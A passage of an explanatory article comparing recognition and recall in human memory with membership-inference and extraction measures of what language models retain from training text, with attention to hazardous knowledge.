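# Recognition without recall in language models, and what it means for hazardous knowledge

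## What are recognition and recall, in people and in language models?

Recognition and recall are the two standard ways of testing memory. In a recognition test, a person sees the material and has to say whether they have seen it before, or which of several options is right. In a recall test, the person has to produce the material from a cue that does not contain it. People generally do better at recognition. For example, someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may pick Canberra from a list of four cities.

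Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show what looks like a similar gap. A model can respond differently to a text it was trained on than to a comparable text it wasn't, yet still fail to reproduce the training text when asked. This gap matters when the material could do harm, because recognition and recall tests can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model "has" it.

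### Recognition and recall in people

A common everyday example is recognizing a face but not remembering the name. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, described seeing a man on a bus and being sure of having seen him before. One then tries to work out where (at work? on television?) and may eventually realize that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial sense of having come across him before, without any details, is familiarity. Remembering the supermarket is recollection, the recovery of details such as where and when. Mandler thought that the two normally operate together and that their effects add up, so the bus example is unusual, and useful because it separates them.

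Even then, his name may not come to mind. *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face* (Burton, Jenkins and Robertson, 2019) cites a diary study of more than 900 everyday failures to identify a person. The diarists sometimes knew a great deal about someone but could not recall the name, but they never recalled a name while knowing nothing else about the person.

Burton and colleagues point out that daily life requires us to recognise faces but recall names, so our everyday trouble with names doesn't show that memory for names is poor. They had 24 people learn 40 unfamiliar faces with their names and then tested recognition of both. Participants were 85 percent correct for names and 73 percent for faces, even when the test used the same photograph. With celebrities the difference disappeared. Consistent with this, *An ecological study of professors' memory for student names and faces*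 found that professors' recall of names fell very sharply after one semester, while their recognition of the same names stayed perfect. Comparing recognition with recall in a language model likewise requires testing both on the same material.

People may still hold memories that they fail to retrieve. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if memory holds it in some form, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cue given. They played lists of up to 48 words to 929 high-school students, with a category name before each word or group of words (such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon"). Half the students then wrote down the words they could remember on blank lines, while the other half did so with the category names printed in front of them. The gap was largest for lists of 48 words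 from 48 categories, with students recalling about 35 words when they had the category names and fewer than 16 when they didn't. Everyone had heard the list under the same conditions, so the difference arose during the test rather than during learning.

Some of the benefit of seeing category names could come from guessing, since anybody can think of a weapon on seeing the word "weapons". Tulving and Pearlstone used word-association norms to estimate how much guessing helped. Even on a list where the category names helped only modestly, guessing could explain less than a tenth of the benefit. They concluded that one cannot infer what is available in memory from what is accessible.

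They did not use a recognition test to show this, because success on one shows only that some trace of the item remains. The person sees the whole item and only has to judge whether they recognise it, so the trace may be too weak for them to produce the item themselves. Giving a better cue and asking for the word again is a stricter method, because the person still has to produce it. The distinction is less clear in ordinary life. Koriat (2000) notes that a person who cannot recall a name now may recall it later, or may recognise it among distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice test.

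An old and natural view treats recognition as part of recall. *Generate-recognize theory*, an entry in Loterre's online vocabulary of research terms, divides recall into a search for stored information and then a decision, based on familiarity, about whether the information found is what was sought. Someone trying to remember the butcher's name, for example, might run through Peter, Martin and Frank until one feels right. The theory explains why recall is usually harder than recognition, since recall requires both a successful search and successful recognition. In its simple form, the theory also predicts that nobody will recall a word they cannot recognise.

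People sometimes fail to recognize words they can recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had 16 students learn 48 word pairs, such as tooth–ache and air–port, until they could supply the second word of every pair when given the first, twice in a row. He then gave them a sheet that mixed the 48 second words with 48 others that also fitted the first words, such as "pick" and "craft", and let them take as long as they liked to pick out the words they had learned. On average, they failed to recognize 4.6 of the 48, about a tenth.

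Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found a much larger effect in general knowledge, with no study phase. He asked 54 students to read 32 surnames and circle those of people famous before 1950. Later they tried to recall the 16 famous surnames from first names and short descriptions. They had failed to circle 53.4 percent of the names they later recalled. Excessive caution in circling does not explain this, because the students wrongly circled 78 names but wrote only 37 wrong names in the recall test.

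Differences in cues explain both results. Many people have the surname Shaw, but "George Bernard" and a few words about a playwright identify one of them. Tulving held that recall cannot beat recognition when both tests offer the same cues, but can when the cue in the recall test gives better access to the memory. Mandler explained the word pairs similarly. To be sure of recognising "port", a person may need to retrieve "air" from it, and this can fail even when "air" brings "port" to mind. The finding refutes the simple two-stage theory, but probably not every version of it. Muter leaned towards a revised version in which a single word or surname has several entries in memory and the two tests may reach different entries.

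Psychologists also disagree about whether familiarity and recollection are separate processes or weaker and stronger levels of one signal. *Perceptual identification task points to continuity between implicit memory and recall* (Mazancieux, Pandiani and Moulin, 2020) supports the single-signal view. Participants identified blurred famous faces more easily when they could also recall the scene that had accompanied the face. *Revisiting the remember–know task* (2020) reports a failed attempt to replicate one of the main experiments supporting two processes, but acknowledges that other kinds of evidence for them exist. According to *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* (2023), behavioural evidence alone has not settled the question.

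People who fail to recall something often feel that they know it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is sure of knowing a word and feels about to remember it. Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, tested 80 adults on famous faces and places and found the state more likely for names that people had learned late or had rarely retrieved. A feeling of knowing is a person's judgement that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested such judgements in two small experiments and found them fairly accurate. Both kinds of feeling can be wrong, and *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, a book chapter, warns against assuming that a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state really knows the word.

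The comparison with language models concerns what a system can tell apart when shown the material and what it can produce from a cue. It does not depend on any of these feelings, and a difference between test scores does not show whether a model experiences anything when it processes a familiar text.

### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get a probability of 0.4, "floor" 0.2 and "carburettor" almost 0. Training a model, scoring text with it and generating text all use these probabilities.

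Training begins with the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, at random values. The training program runs through an enormous body of text and, at each position, shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Each document leaves only its effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of all the others, and the program does not store a separate copy of the text in the model. Chatbot developers then train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This can change what the model writes without erasing what it learned before.

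To generate text, the software running a model needs a rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. It may always take the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text.

To score a finished passage, a tester feeds it to the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to the actual token at each position. The model doesn't choose any tokens, so it can score a text that it would never write. Suppose it predicts a 100-token passage almost perfectly, except at one position, where the correct token gets 0.45 and another token gets 0.55. The passage still scores very well, and because the tester's text supplies the correct token at that position, the error doesn't carry over into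 later predictions. But software that always takes the most probable token will write the wrong one, and the model will then predict the rest from a text that contains the error. Sampling doesn't help much with long passages either. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage comes out about once in 38,000 attempts.

Scoring resembles a recognition test because the text is supplied, and writing from a prompt resembles recall, with the prompt as the cue. The comparison is imperfect. A person in a recognition test judges whether an item is old or new, whereas a score is a number that someone else reads from the model, which makes no such judgement. A high score also need not reflect memory of that text. "Please do not hesitate to contact me" is easy to predict even in a letter the model never saw. For this reason, familiarity in a model usually means that a text gets a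 higher probability than comparable unseen material. Since scoring and writing use the same next-token probabilities, a gap between them is not evidence of two separate memory stores.

Tulving and Pearlstone's terms are easier to apply to language models. Information is available if the weights hold it in some form, and accessible if the given prompt brings it out. A failed prompt doesn't show whether the information is missing or the cue was poor, just as the students' blank lines didn't.

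Memory in the weights also differs from a model's use of text in the current conversation. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of Tulving's tests with a list of 48 words in the prompt. When the list and the question were in one message, the model recognised every list word it was asked about and did not wrongly accept any others. But when it was given one list word as a cue and asked to name the matching list word, it succeeded only 46 percent of the time. People in Tulving's original experiment scored 78 percent on recognition and 69 percent on that recall task. When the list was in an earlier message, the model accepted 46 percent of the list words and between 41 and 50 percent of the others, so it could not tell them apart. In recall, it now tended to answer with ordinary associates of the cue, whether or not they were on the list. These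 figures do show a gap between recognition and recall, but they come from one weak model reading back its own prompt, so they are poor evidence about memory for training text.

### Passages and facts

Language models can retain both passages and facts from training, and discussions of "memorisation" often don't distinguish the two. A passage is a particular sequence of words, such as the opening paragraph of a novel. A fact can be worded in many ways. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's government sits in its capital, Canberra" both convey which city is the capital. A model may learn that fact well from thousands of differently worded documents without being able to reproduce any of them. It may also continue a well-known text word for word but fail to answer a simple question about its content. A test for a passage should therefore compare wording, while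 a test for a fact should accept any correct phrasing. A model may know a fact even if it assigns a low probability to one sentence that states it.

Hazardous knowledge is information that would substantially help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological or chemical weapon or through a cyberattack. It consists mostly of facts and how they fit together. Someone who wants to misuse a model does not need the exact wording of a scientific paper if the model can explain what the paper found. Even a sound experiment on verbatim passages may therefore leave the question about hazardous knowledge open.

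Copyright disputes are often about exact wording, and so are many privacy disputes, where the worry is that a model will repeat a private email or a page of someone's records. But privacy can also depend on facts. A telephone number is an exact string of digits, but whose number it is is a fact, and a model could reveal that fact in a sentence nobody has written before.

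## How do probability, membership and generation measures map onto recognition and recall?

Almost every measure of a language model's memory for a passage starts from the probability the model assigns to that passage. Recognition measures compare this probability with those of text the model was not trained on. Recall measures check whether it is high enough for the model to generate the passage. The measures below all test memory for exact wording, not for facts.

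### Passage probability and loss

To test memory for a training passage, a researcher usually cuts it in two. The first part, the prefix, serves as the prompt, and the second, the suffix, is what the model would have to produce. Fifty tokens for each part is a common choice. Scoring the suffix after the prefix gives a probability for each of its tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, multiply these to get the generation probability of the suffix, q:

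q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The result depends on the prompt and on the rule for choosing tokens. Top-k sampling, for instance, draws only from the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. This raises q if every suffix token is among those k, and makes it zero if any is not.

Loss puts the same information on a different scale. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and for a passage researchers often take the average:

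loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₅₀) / 50

The less likely a token is, the more it adds to the loss, and a token with a probability of 1 adds nothing. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a low loss looks like a sign of memory.

Neither number measures memory on its own, because some text is easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if it was trained only on the second.

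### Comparing a seen text with unseen ones

The simplest comparison is a forced choice between two texts. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained models on a set of sentences and then paired each sentence with an unseen one. A trial counted as correct if

loss(seen sentence) < loss(unseen sentence)

This imitates recognition tests in which people pick which of two items they have seen before. In the basic version, Orhan chose the training sentences at random so that differences in predictability would average out over many pairs.

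The unseen sentence determines how precise the memory has to be. If the unseen sentence is about something else, a rough memory of the original's subject may be enough. Orhan therefore also used paraphrases, and copies with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Telling these from the original requires some memory of the wording.

With many unseen alternatives, the forced choice becomes a ranking. Carlini and colleagues added the made-up sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training data and then compared its probability with those of all the other nine-digit versions. The planted sentence came first out of a billion. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. They express such rankings as exposure:

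exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Ranking first among a billion candidates gives an exposure of about 30, while ranking in the middle gives 1. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) relates this scale to membership inference, the task of judging whether a given text was in the training data. At an exposure of 10, only about one candidate in 1,000 ranks as high as the planted text. A test that labelled everything at or above that level "seen" would therefore mislabel about one unseen candidate in 1,000.

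*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses rankings on planted codes because a ranking can detect a slight rise in a code's probability even when generation tests show no sign of memory. But the model will not necessarily write a text that ranks first. In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number began with 2, while the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so software that always took the most probable token would have gone wrong at the first digit.

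### Membership inference

In a forced choice, the tester knows that one of the two texts is old. Membership inference is harder because the tester must judge each text on its own. The simplest method labels a text "seen" if its raw loss is below some threshold. This creates the "Mary had a little lamb" problem, where predictable text falls below the threshold whether or not the model was trained on it. An odd text can also stay above the threshold even if training lowered its loss a great deal.

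Reference models help to separate the two. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many models of the same kind, some with the text in their training data and some without it, and records each one's loss on the text. This gives two bell curves. The tester then asks which curve better fits the loss of the model under test:

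LiRA score = (likelihood of this loss among models that had the text) / (likelihood of this loss among models that did not)

Suppose models trained on a certain passage have an average loss of 1.2 on it, models not trained on it average 1.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model under test has a loss of 1.25, the score is about 400, which is strong evidence that it was trained on the passage. A stock phrase might have a much lower loss of 0.3. But if models not trained on the phrase also have losses around 0.3, the score is close to 1 and the low loss is no evidence of memory.

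By a standard result in statistics, no test detects more true cases at a given false-positive rate than a likelihood-ratio test. The ideal version would compare the likelihood of the whole trained model under each hypothesis, but nobody can calculate that. LiRA uses only the loss, so it can miss traces that show up elsewhere.

LiRA also takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used 128 reference models for their main experiments. A version that needs less compute trains only models without the text and measures how unusual the observed loss would be among them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes both versions and notes that, among methods that see only a model's outputs, researchers widely regard LiRA as the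 best at very low false-positive rates.

A matched comparison avoids training any reference models. LiRA holds the text fixed and varies the model, whereas a matched comparison holds the model fixed and varies the text. In the version by Cooper and colleagues, the tester collects N passages that the model never met, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length, and scores them in exactly the same way as the passage in question. Then

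p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The tester claims that the model remembers a passage only if p is no larger than a false-positive rate chosen beforehand. With 999 unseen passages for comparison, a passage that beats them all gets p = 0.001. The test's reliability depends on how well the unseen passages match the tested one, and it can be hard to find passages that are both comparable and truly unseen, since new books quote old ones.

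### How good is a membership test?

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Ties aside, AUC is also the test's expected accuracy at picking the seen text from such a pair, so it corresponds directly to accuracy on the two-option recognition tests that psychologists give to people.

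Average accuracy can hide how much a test reveals about particular people, though. Carlini and colleagues imagine one test that identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 percent of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is practically useless.

They found a similar problem with the raw-loss test on an image classifier. The test was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time among the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the clearest cases of images used in training. It did well at identifying images that had not been used in training.

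For this reason they recommend reporting the detection rate at a low false-positive rate: what share of seen items does the test catch if it may wrongly flag only, say, one unseen item in 1,000? At that level the raw-loss test caught none. (Computer scientists also call the detection rate "recall", which has nothing to do with producing something from memory.)

### How much difference did this text make?

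Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a model's performance on a text depends on having that text in the training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

memorisation of x = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens that match the model's top prediction, given the true text so far. For each dataset, 400 small models were trained, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data for about 100 models and missing for about 300, and the same 400 models could be used for every document.

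A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Notices about stock options, which differ only in the company and the figures, scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one of them still learns the template from the others. Zhang and colleagues intended the measure to work this way. They compare it to memory for particular events, as opposed to general knowledge, a distinction they take from Tulving and other psychologists.

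The measure belongs with recognition, since the tester supplies the correct text at every step, but a low score does not rule out recall. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small model on different selections of questions and answers, and included near-copies of some answers. The average score, calculated from loss instead of accuracy, was 0.50 for records with near-copies and 1.41 for unique ones. Yet when prompted with the questions, the models reproduced the answers much more closely for the records with near-copies (0.36 against 0.07 on a scale of textual overlap from 0 to 1). Removing any single one of these records made little difference because the near-copies had taught the models much the same text.

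The choice of baseline can even reverse the order in which a model seems to memorise things. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, applied three rules to the same training runs, using strings from an artificial language:

- Under a fixed threshold, memorisation begins when the loss on a string falls below a set value, here 0.2.
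- Under the counterfactual rule, it begins when the loss falls below that of a model without the string at the same stage of training.
- Under their own contextual rule, it begins when the loss falls below the *best* value that a model without the string ever reaches.

Under the fixed threshold, the model memorised the most frequent of three strings first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The other two rules gave the opposite order. Frequent strings share more of their patterns with the rest of the language, so a model can learn to predict them well without training on them. The loss on these strings then takes longer to fall below the level that general learning alone would have reached.

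### Getting the passage out

The usual test of recall prompts the model with a passage's prefix and checks whether it writes the suffix. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call this discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the result for each passage is yes or no.

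Greedy extraction can miss passages that the model is quite likely to write. Hayes and colleagues show a case from Pythia 12B, an openly available model. The correct token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions of the suffix, but the second most probable at the next. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage, although the correct token would have been the top choice at every later position if it had continued correctly. Top-k sampling produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2 percent per try.

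They therefore propose probabilistic extraction, which asks how likely the passage is to appear at least once in n tries. If each try succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach a chance of P, the number of tries must be at least

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single pass over the full text gives q, so the tester does not have to generate anything. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the predicted chances matched the observed ones. Probabilistic extraction therefore predicts recall by scoring a finished text, as recognition tests do.

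### A 50-token passage in numbers

Suppose the tokens in a 50-token suffix have a geometric mean probability of 0.9. Then q, the product of the 50 token probabilities, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. About 450 tries give a 90 percent chance of seeing the passage at least once. The table gives q and the number of tries for lower averages.

| Average token probability | Average loss | q for 50 tokens | Tries for a 90% chance |
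|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.005 | about 450 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

At a thousand tries a second, the passage with an average of 0.5 would take about 80,000 years to generate. The one with 0.3 would take about 10 million billion years, so nobody will ever see it by sampling from the model.

Now suppose that comparable passages outside the model's training data average 0.2. The passage with 0.3 is then about 640 million times as probable as they are. If unseen passages rarely average close to 0.3, a tester who has the text can tell that the model was trained on it even though the model will never write it, which is recognition without recall. If some unseen passages also averaged 0.3, the ratio would not show that the model was trained on this one. Probabilities this small occur in practice.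 With 50-token pieces of books, Cooper and colleagues found that values as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be enough to support a claim of memory.

The numbers of tries assume sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would produce the passage on the first attempt if each token of the passage had a probability of 0.9. It would also do so at 0.3 if the correct token were the most probable one at all 50 positions.

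### Why the measures come apart

Recognition depends on the ratio of a passage's probability to a baseline, while recall depends on the probability itself. Training can make a very improbable passage many times more likely and still leave its probability very low, so a model can recognize a passage that it is unlikely to recall.

A longer passage is easier to recognize, because each token adds evidence that the model has seen it, but harder to generate, because each token is another chance for error. In the example, seeing the passage made each token 1.5 times as probable as in comparable unseen text. These ratios multiply to about 58 over 10 tokens and 640 million over 50. The chance of generating the whole passage falls from about one in 170,000 for 10 tokens to 7 × 10⁻²⁷ for 50.

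*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that further training on a text raises the probability of the correct token even at positions where other tokens remain more probable, so greedy generation still gets those positions wrong.

The same gap appeared in Smart Compose, Google's product for completing sentences in emails. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in its training data. A phrase inserted 10,000 times became about 1,000 times as probable as other random phrases, but was still not a likely output. In the language models that Hayes and colleagues trained, LiRA's success on a text also did not correlate with how easy the text was to extract.

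A model may also write a training text without remembering it. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many models can do whether or not that exact sequence was in their training data. Here q is high, but so is the baseline. Tulving and Pearlstone also had to allow for correct guesses, because their students could guess "bomb" from "weapons". A prompt that contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it is an even clearer case, because it tests copying rather than memory.

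Recall from training therefore needs both conditions. Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractably memorised only if its probability exceeds the matched baseline and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. A passage that meets only the first condition is memorised but not extractable. If a passage fails the first condition, we can't tell whether it is memorised, because a different prompt or score might still reveal memorisation.

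Probability comparisons can also miss the effects of training. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) studied models trained on test problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In this case, the reward did not depend on the reference solutions. The models' behaviour on those problems could change without probability-based membership tests becoming any better at identifying the problems as training data. A negative result from such a test therefore does not show that the training had no effect.

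### Can search turn recognition into recall?

Under the two-stage theory of recall, anyone who can recognise the right answer could in principle find it by trying every possibility, as someone might find the butcher's name by reading through a telephone directory.

The same argument applies to models. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning (2017)* gives an early version for records with one missing value, in which an attacker fills in a possible value and uses a membership test to check whether the completed record was in the training data. Levi and Dagan (2026) prove the general argument in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*. If the training texts come from a known list of candidates, an attacker can run a membership test on the whole list and keep the texts that pass. If the test identifies a good share of the training texts and has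 a small enough false-positive rate, the texts kept will very probably include many training texts and nothing else.

The false-positive rate has to be very small. Leaving out constants, the theorem for 1,000 training texts and a 1 percent risk of error uses a list of 100 million candidates and a false-positive rate of one in 10 billion, so the expected number of false alarms over the whole list is 0.01. At a rate of one in 1,000, which is already considered strict for a membership test, the same list would produce about 100,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real finds.

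The theorem also assumes that the person searching designed the data distribution and has the list. Levi and Dagan note that membership inference does not yield reconstruction in general.

The number of candidates to search grows very quickly with length. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, few enough to score them all. A passage of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10²³⁵. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10⁵⁰ candidates, and the false-positive rate would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁰ to keep the expected number of false alarms under one. A matched comparison with N unseen passages cannot establish a rate below 1/(N + 1), so no feasible number of passages would be enough. Levi and Dagan find an efficient method for some exponentially large sets, but only for data built to fall into a manageable number of categories, with one candidate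 to test in each.

Using the model's own probabilities to guide the search takes far fewer tries than testing candidates blindly. Sampling already does this, but it still needs about 1/q tries on average, or about 10²⁶ for the passage with 0.3. Methods that follow several likely continuations at once can do better, but they also miss the passage if a correct token ranks too low. So search can make up for missing recall when the answer is short and comes from a small known set, but much less often when it is a long passage.

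### The measures side by side

| Measure | What the tester must already hold | Kind of memory tested | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage probability or loss alone | The passage | Neither, since it mixes memory with predictability | Training may have raised a probability that is still low |
| Forced choice | The seen text and a comparable unseen one | Recognition | The unseen text may simply be easier to predict |
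| Rank among candidates (exposure) | The planted text and a list of alternatives | Recognition | Some alternatives may be more natural, or the trace may be too weak to move the rank |
| Membership inference by raw loss | The text and a threshold | Recognition, with predictability mixed in | The model may remember a text that is hard to predict |
| LiRA | The text and many reference models | Recognition | Training may have left traces that do not show in the loss |
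| Matched comparison | The passage and comparable unseen passages | Recognition | Another prompt or score may reveal memory |
| AUC | A set of texts known to be seen or unseen | Recognition, on average | A few texts may still be easy to recognise |
| Detection rate at a low false-positive rate | The same kind of set, with many unseen texts | Confident recognition | There may be a weak signal across many texts |
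| Counterfactual memorisation | The text and many models trained with and without it | Recognition that depends on this one text | Near-copies may have taught the model the same wording |
| Greedy extraction | The prefix as a prompt and the suffix to check against | Recall in one attempt | One wrong token may have hidden the rest, and sampling or another prompt may work |
| Probabilistic extraction | The whole passage and its token probabilities | Recall within n tries, if q also beats the baseline | The passage may still be recognisable, or come out with another prompt |

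## What does a model retain of a text it has seen once?

A language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times. GPT-3, for example, trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of about 500 billion, so by Orhan's calculation it saw each text less than once on average. To find out what a model retains of such a text, researchers have to control how often the text appears in training.

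Two experiments on this question seem to disagree. In Orhan's experiment, the model recognized texts almost perfectly after a single exposure. In a much larger experiment from 2026, a single exposure left a trace that was rarely enough to identify a document. The results probably differ mainly because Orhan's training method made each text affect the model far more strongly than ordinary training does.

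### Sentences studied one to three times

Orhan started with 19 already trained models, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). He took sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data and trained each model on 600 of them, for one, two or three passes. The figure of 600 comes from a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard on people's memory for sentences.

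After one pass, almost every model gave the studied sentence a lower loss than an unrelated one in nearly all pairs, a better result than Shepard's participants achieved. Accuracy was lower when the alternative was a paraphrase or differed by one word, but it was still very high. After two passes, it was close to perfect in every version of the test.

Recall took more passes than recognition. Orhan gave each model the first half of a sentence and compared its greedy continuation with the real one. After one pass, no model came near perfect recall overall, though BLOOM 7B did recall some sentences perfectly. Those sentences were shorter than the rest on average, but had been no easier for the model to predict before that pass. After two passes, the best models, typically the larger ones, did very well on ordinary sentences, and after three most models were almost perfect.

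He then tested how long the memories lasted. After training GPT-J 6B on the study sentences three times, he trained it on news text for up to 100,000 updates (an update is one adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of text). Recall fell sharply within about ten updates and more slowly after that, while recognition declined much less. At the end, the model could still complete a few of the sentences almost perfectly.

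The clearest case involved strings of 25 random words from *Moby-Dick*. Recall of these strings dropped to chance after about ten updates, but the model still gave studied strings a lower loss than unstudied ones. Neither kind has grammar or meaning that would make it easier to predict, so this is good evidence that recognition outlasted recall. Recognition of the random strings fell much faster when the alternative was an ordinary English sentence, because training on news made ordinary English more probable.

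Part of the gap may come from the recall test, which used greedy decoding. Orhan thinks this is probably too strict and that sampling would give a fuller picture. He also notes that his recognition tests don't show which features of a sentence the model relied on. None of his models had more than 13 billion parameters or had been trained to follow instructions. He tested retention only on GPT-J 6B and on a copy that he trained briefly from scratch.

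*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports the same pattern for facts. Eight open models were taught invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. With further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined gradually and then levelled off. The judging score also counted how often a model rejected wrong answers, so always saying yes would not have helped.

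### Documents seen once in ordinary training

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied single exposures during the training of a real model. They chose OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, because the Allen Institute for AI has published its training data, settings and intermediate versions. The institute trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a shorter stage called mid-training.

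Banaei and colleagues reran the mid-training with the same text in the same order, but replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with documents of their own. The institute's original run, which did not include these documents, served as the control.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages or StackExchange posts. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and predictability. One of them, chosen by coin flip, went into the training data. The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the chosen document once. From these pairs, the researchers had excluded any document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with the earlier training data.

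A document's gain is the rise in its average log-probability per token from the twin to the rerun model. The inserted documents gained 0.0221 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token more than their partners, so one exposure made each token about 2 percent more probable on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4 percent of pairs.

This is clear evidence of memory across thousands of documents, but weak evidence about any one of them. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767. A single threshold for all documents, set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the unseen ones, caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. The standard deviation of the effect across pairs (0.0309) was larger than the average effect. When documents are pooled, 13 matched pairs would usually be enough to detect training on a whole collection.

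Documents that neither run had seen gained too. Unseen arXiv papers gained about 0.042 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion added for an arXiv paper. About 90 percent of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the rerun model had probably become better at predicting arXiv papers in general, although technical differences between the two runs may have contributed. Without unseen papers for comparison, a tester could mistake this improvement for memory of a particular paper.

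The trace of a document also depended on its format. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX, the markup many scientists write in, and later scored text taken from PDFs of the same papers. This made the effect about a third as large, though the estimate is rough.

### Repeated exposure

The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The first three columns of the table give Banaei and colleagues' results for arXiv papers. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming for simplicity that every token benefits equally.

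| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Papers caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Increase in the probability of a 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% | 3 times |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% | 7 times |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% | 55 times |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% | 2,900 times |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 100% | 6 × 10¹⁵ times |

The detection rates for repeated papers are approximate, since each relies on about 100 unseen papers or fewer.

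Banaei and colleagues scored documents but did not test whether the model could generate them. The last column gives an idea of how far recall would lag behind recognition. At 32 copies, the membership test caught every paper. That many copies would raise the chance of generating all of the earlier example, a 50-token passage with an average token probability of 0.3, to only about one in 24 billion. Real gains are uneven, so the model would generate some passages after far fewer copies.

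Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured both loss and verbatim recall on the same passages in *Hubble*. They trained models from scratch and inserted each text into the training data a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. For Wikipedia passages in a model with 8 billion parameters, the loss was measurably lower after 4 copies, but verbatim recall began to appear only at 16. When they used five times as much other training text, memory for most kinds of inserted text grew more slowly with the number of copies.

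### What later training removes

Banaei and colleagues also scored the documents on 24 versions of the model saved during the rerun. A document's gain jumped after the model trained on it, then shrank.

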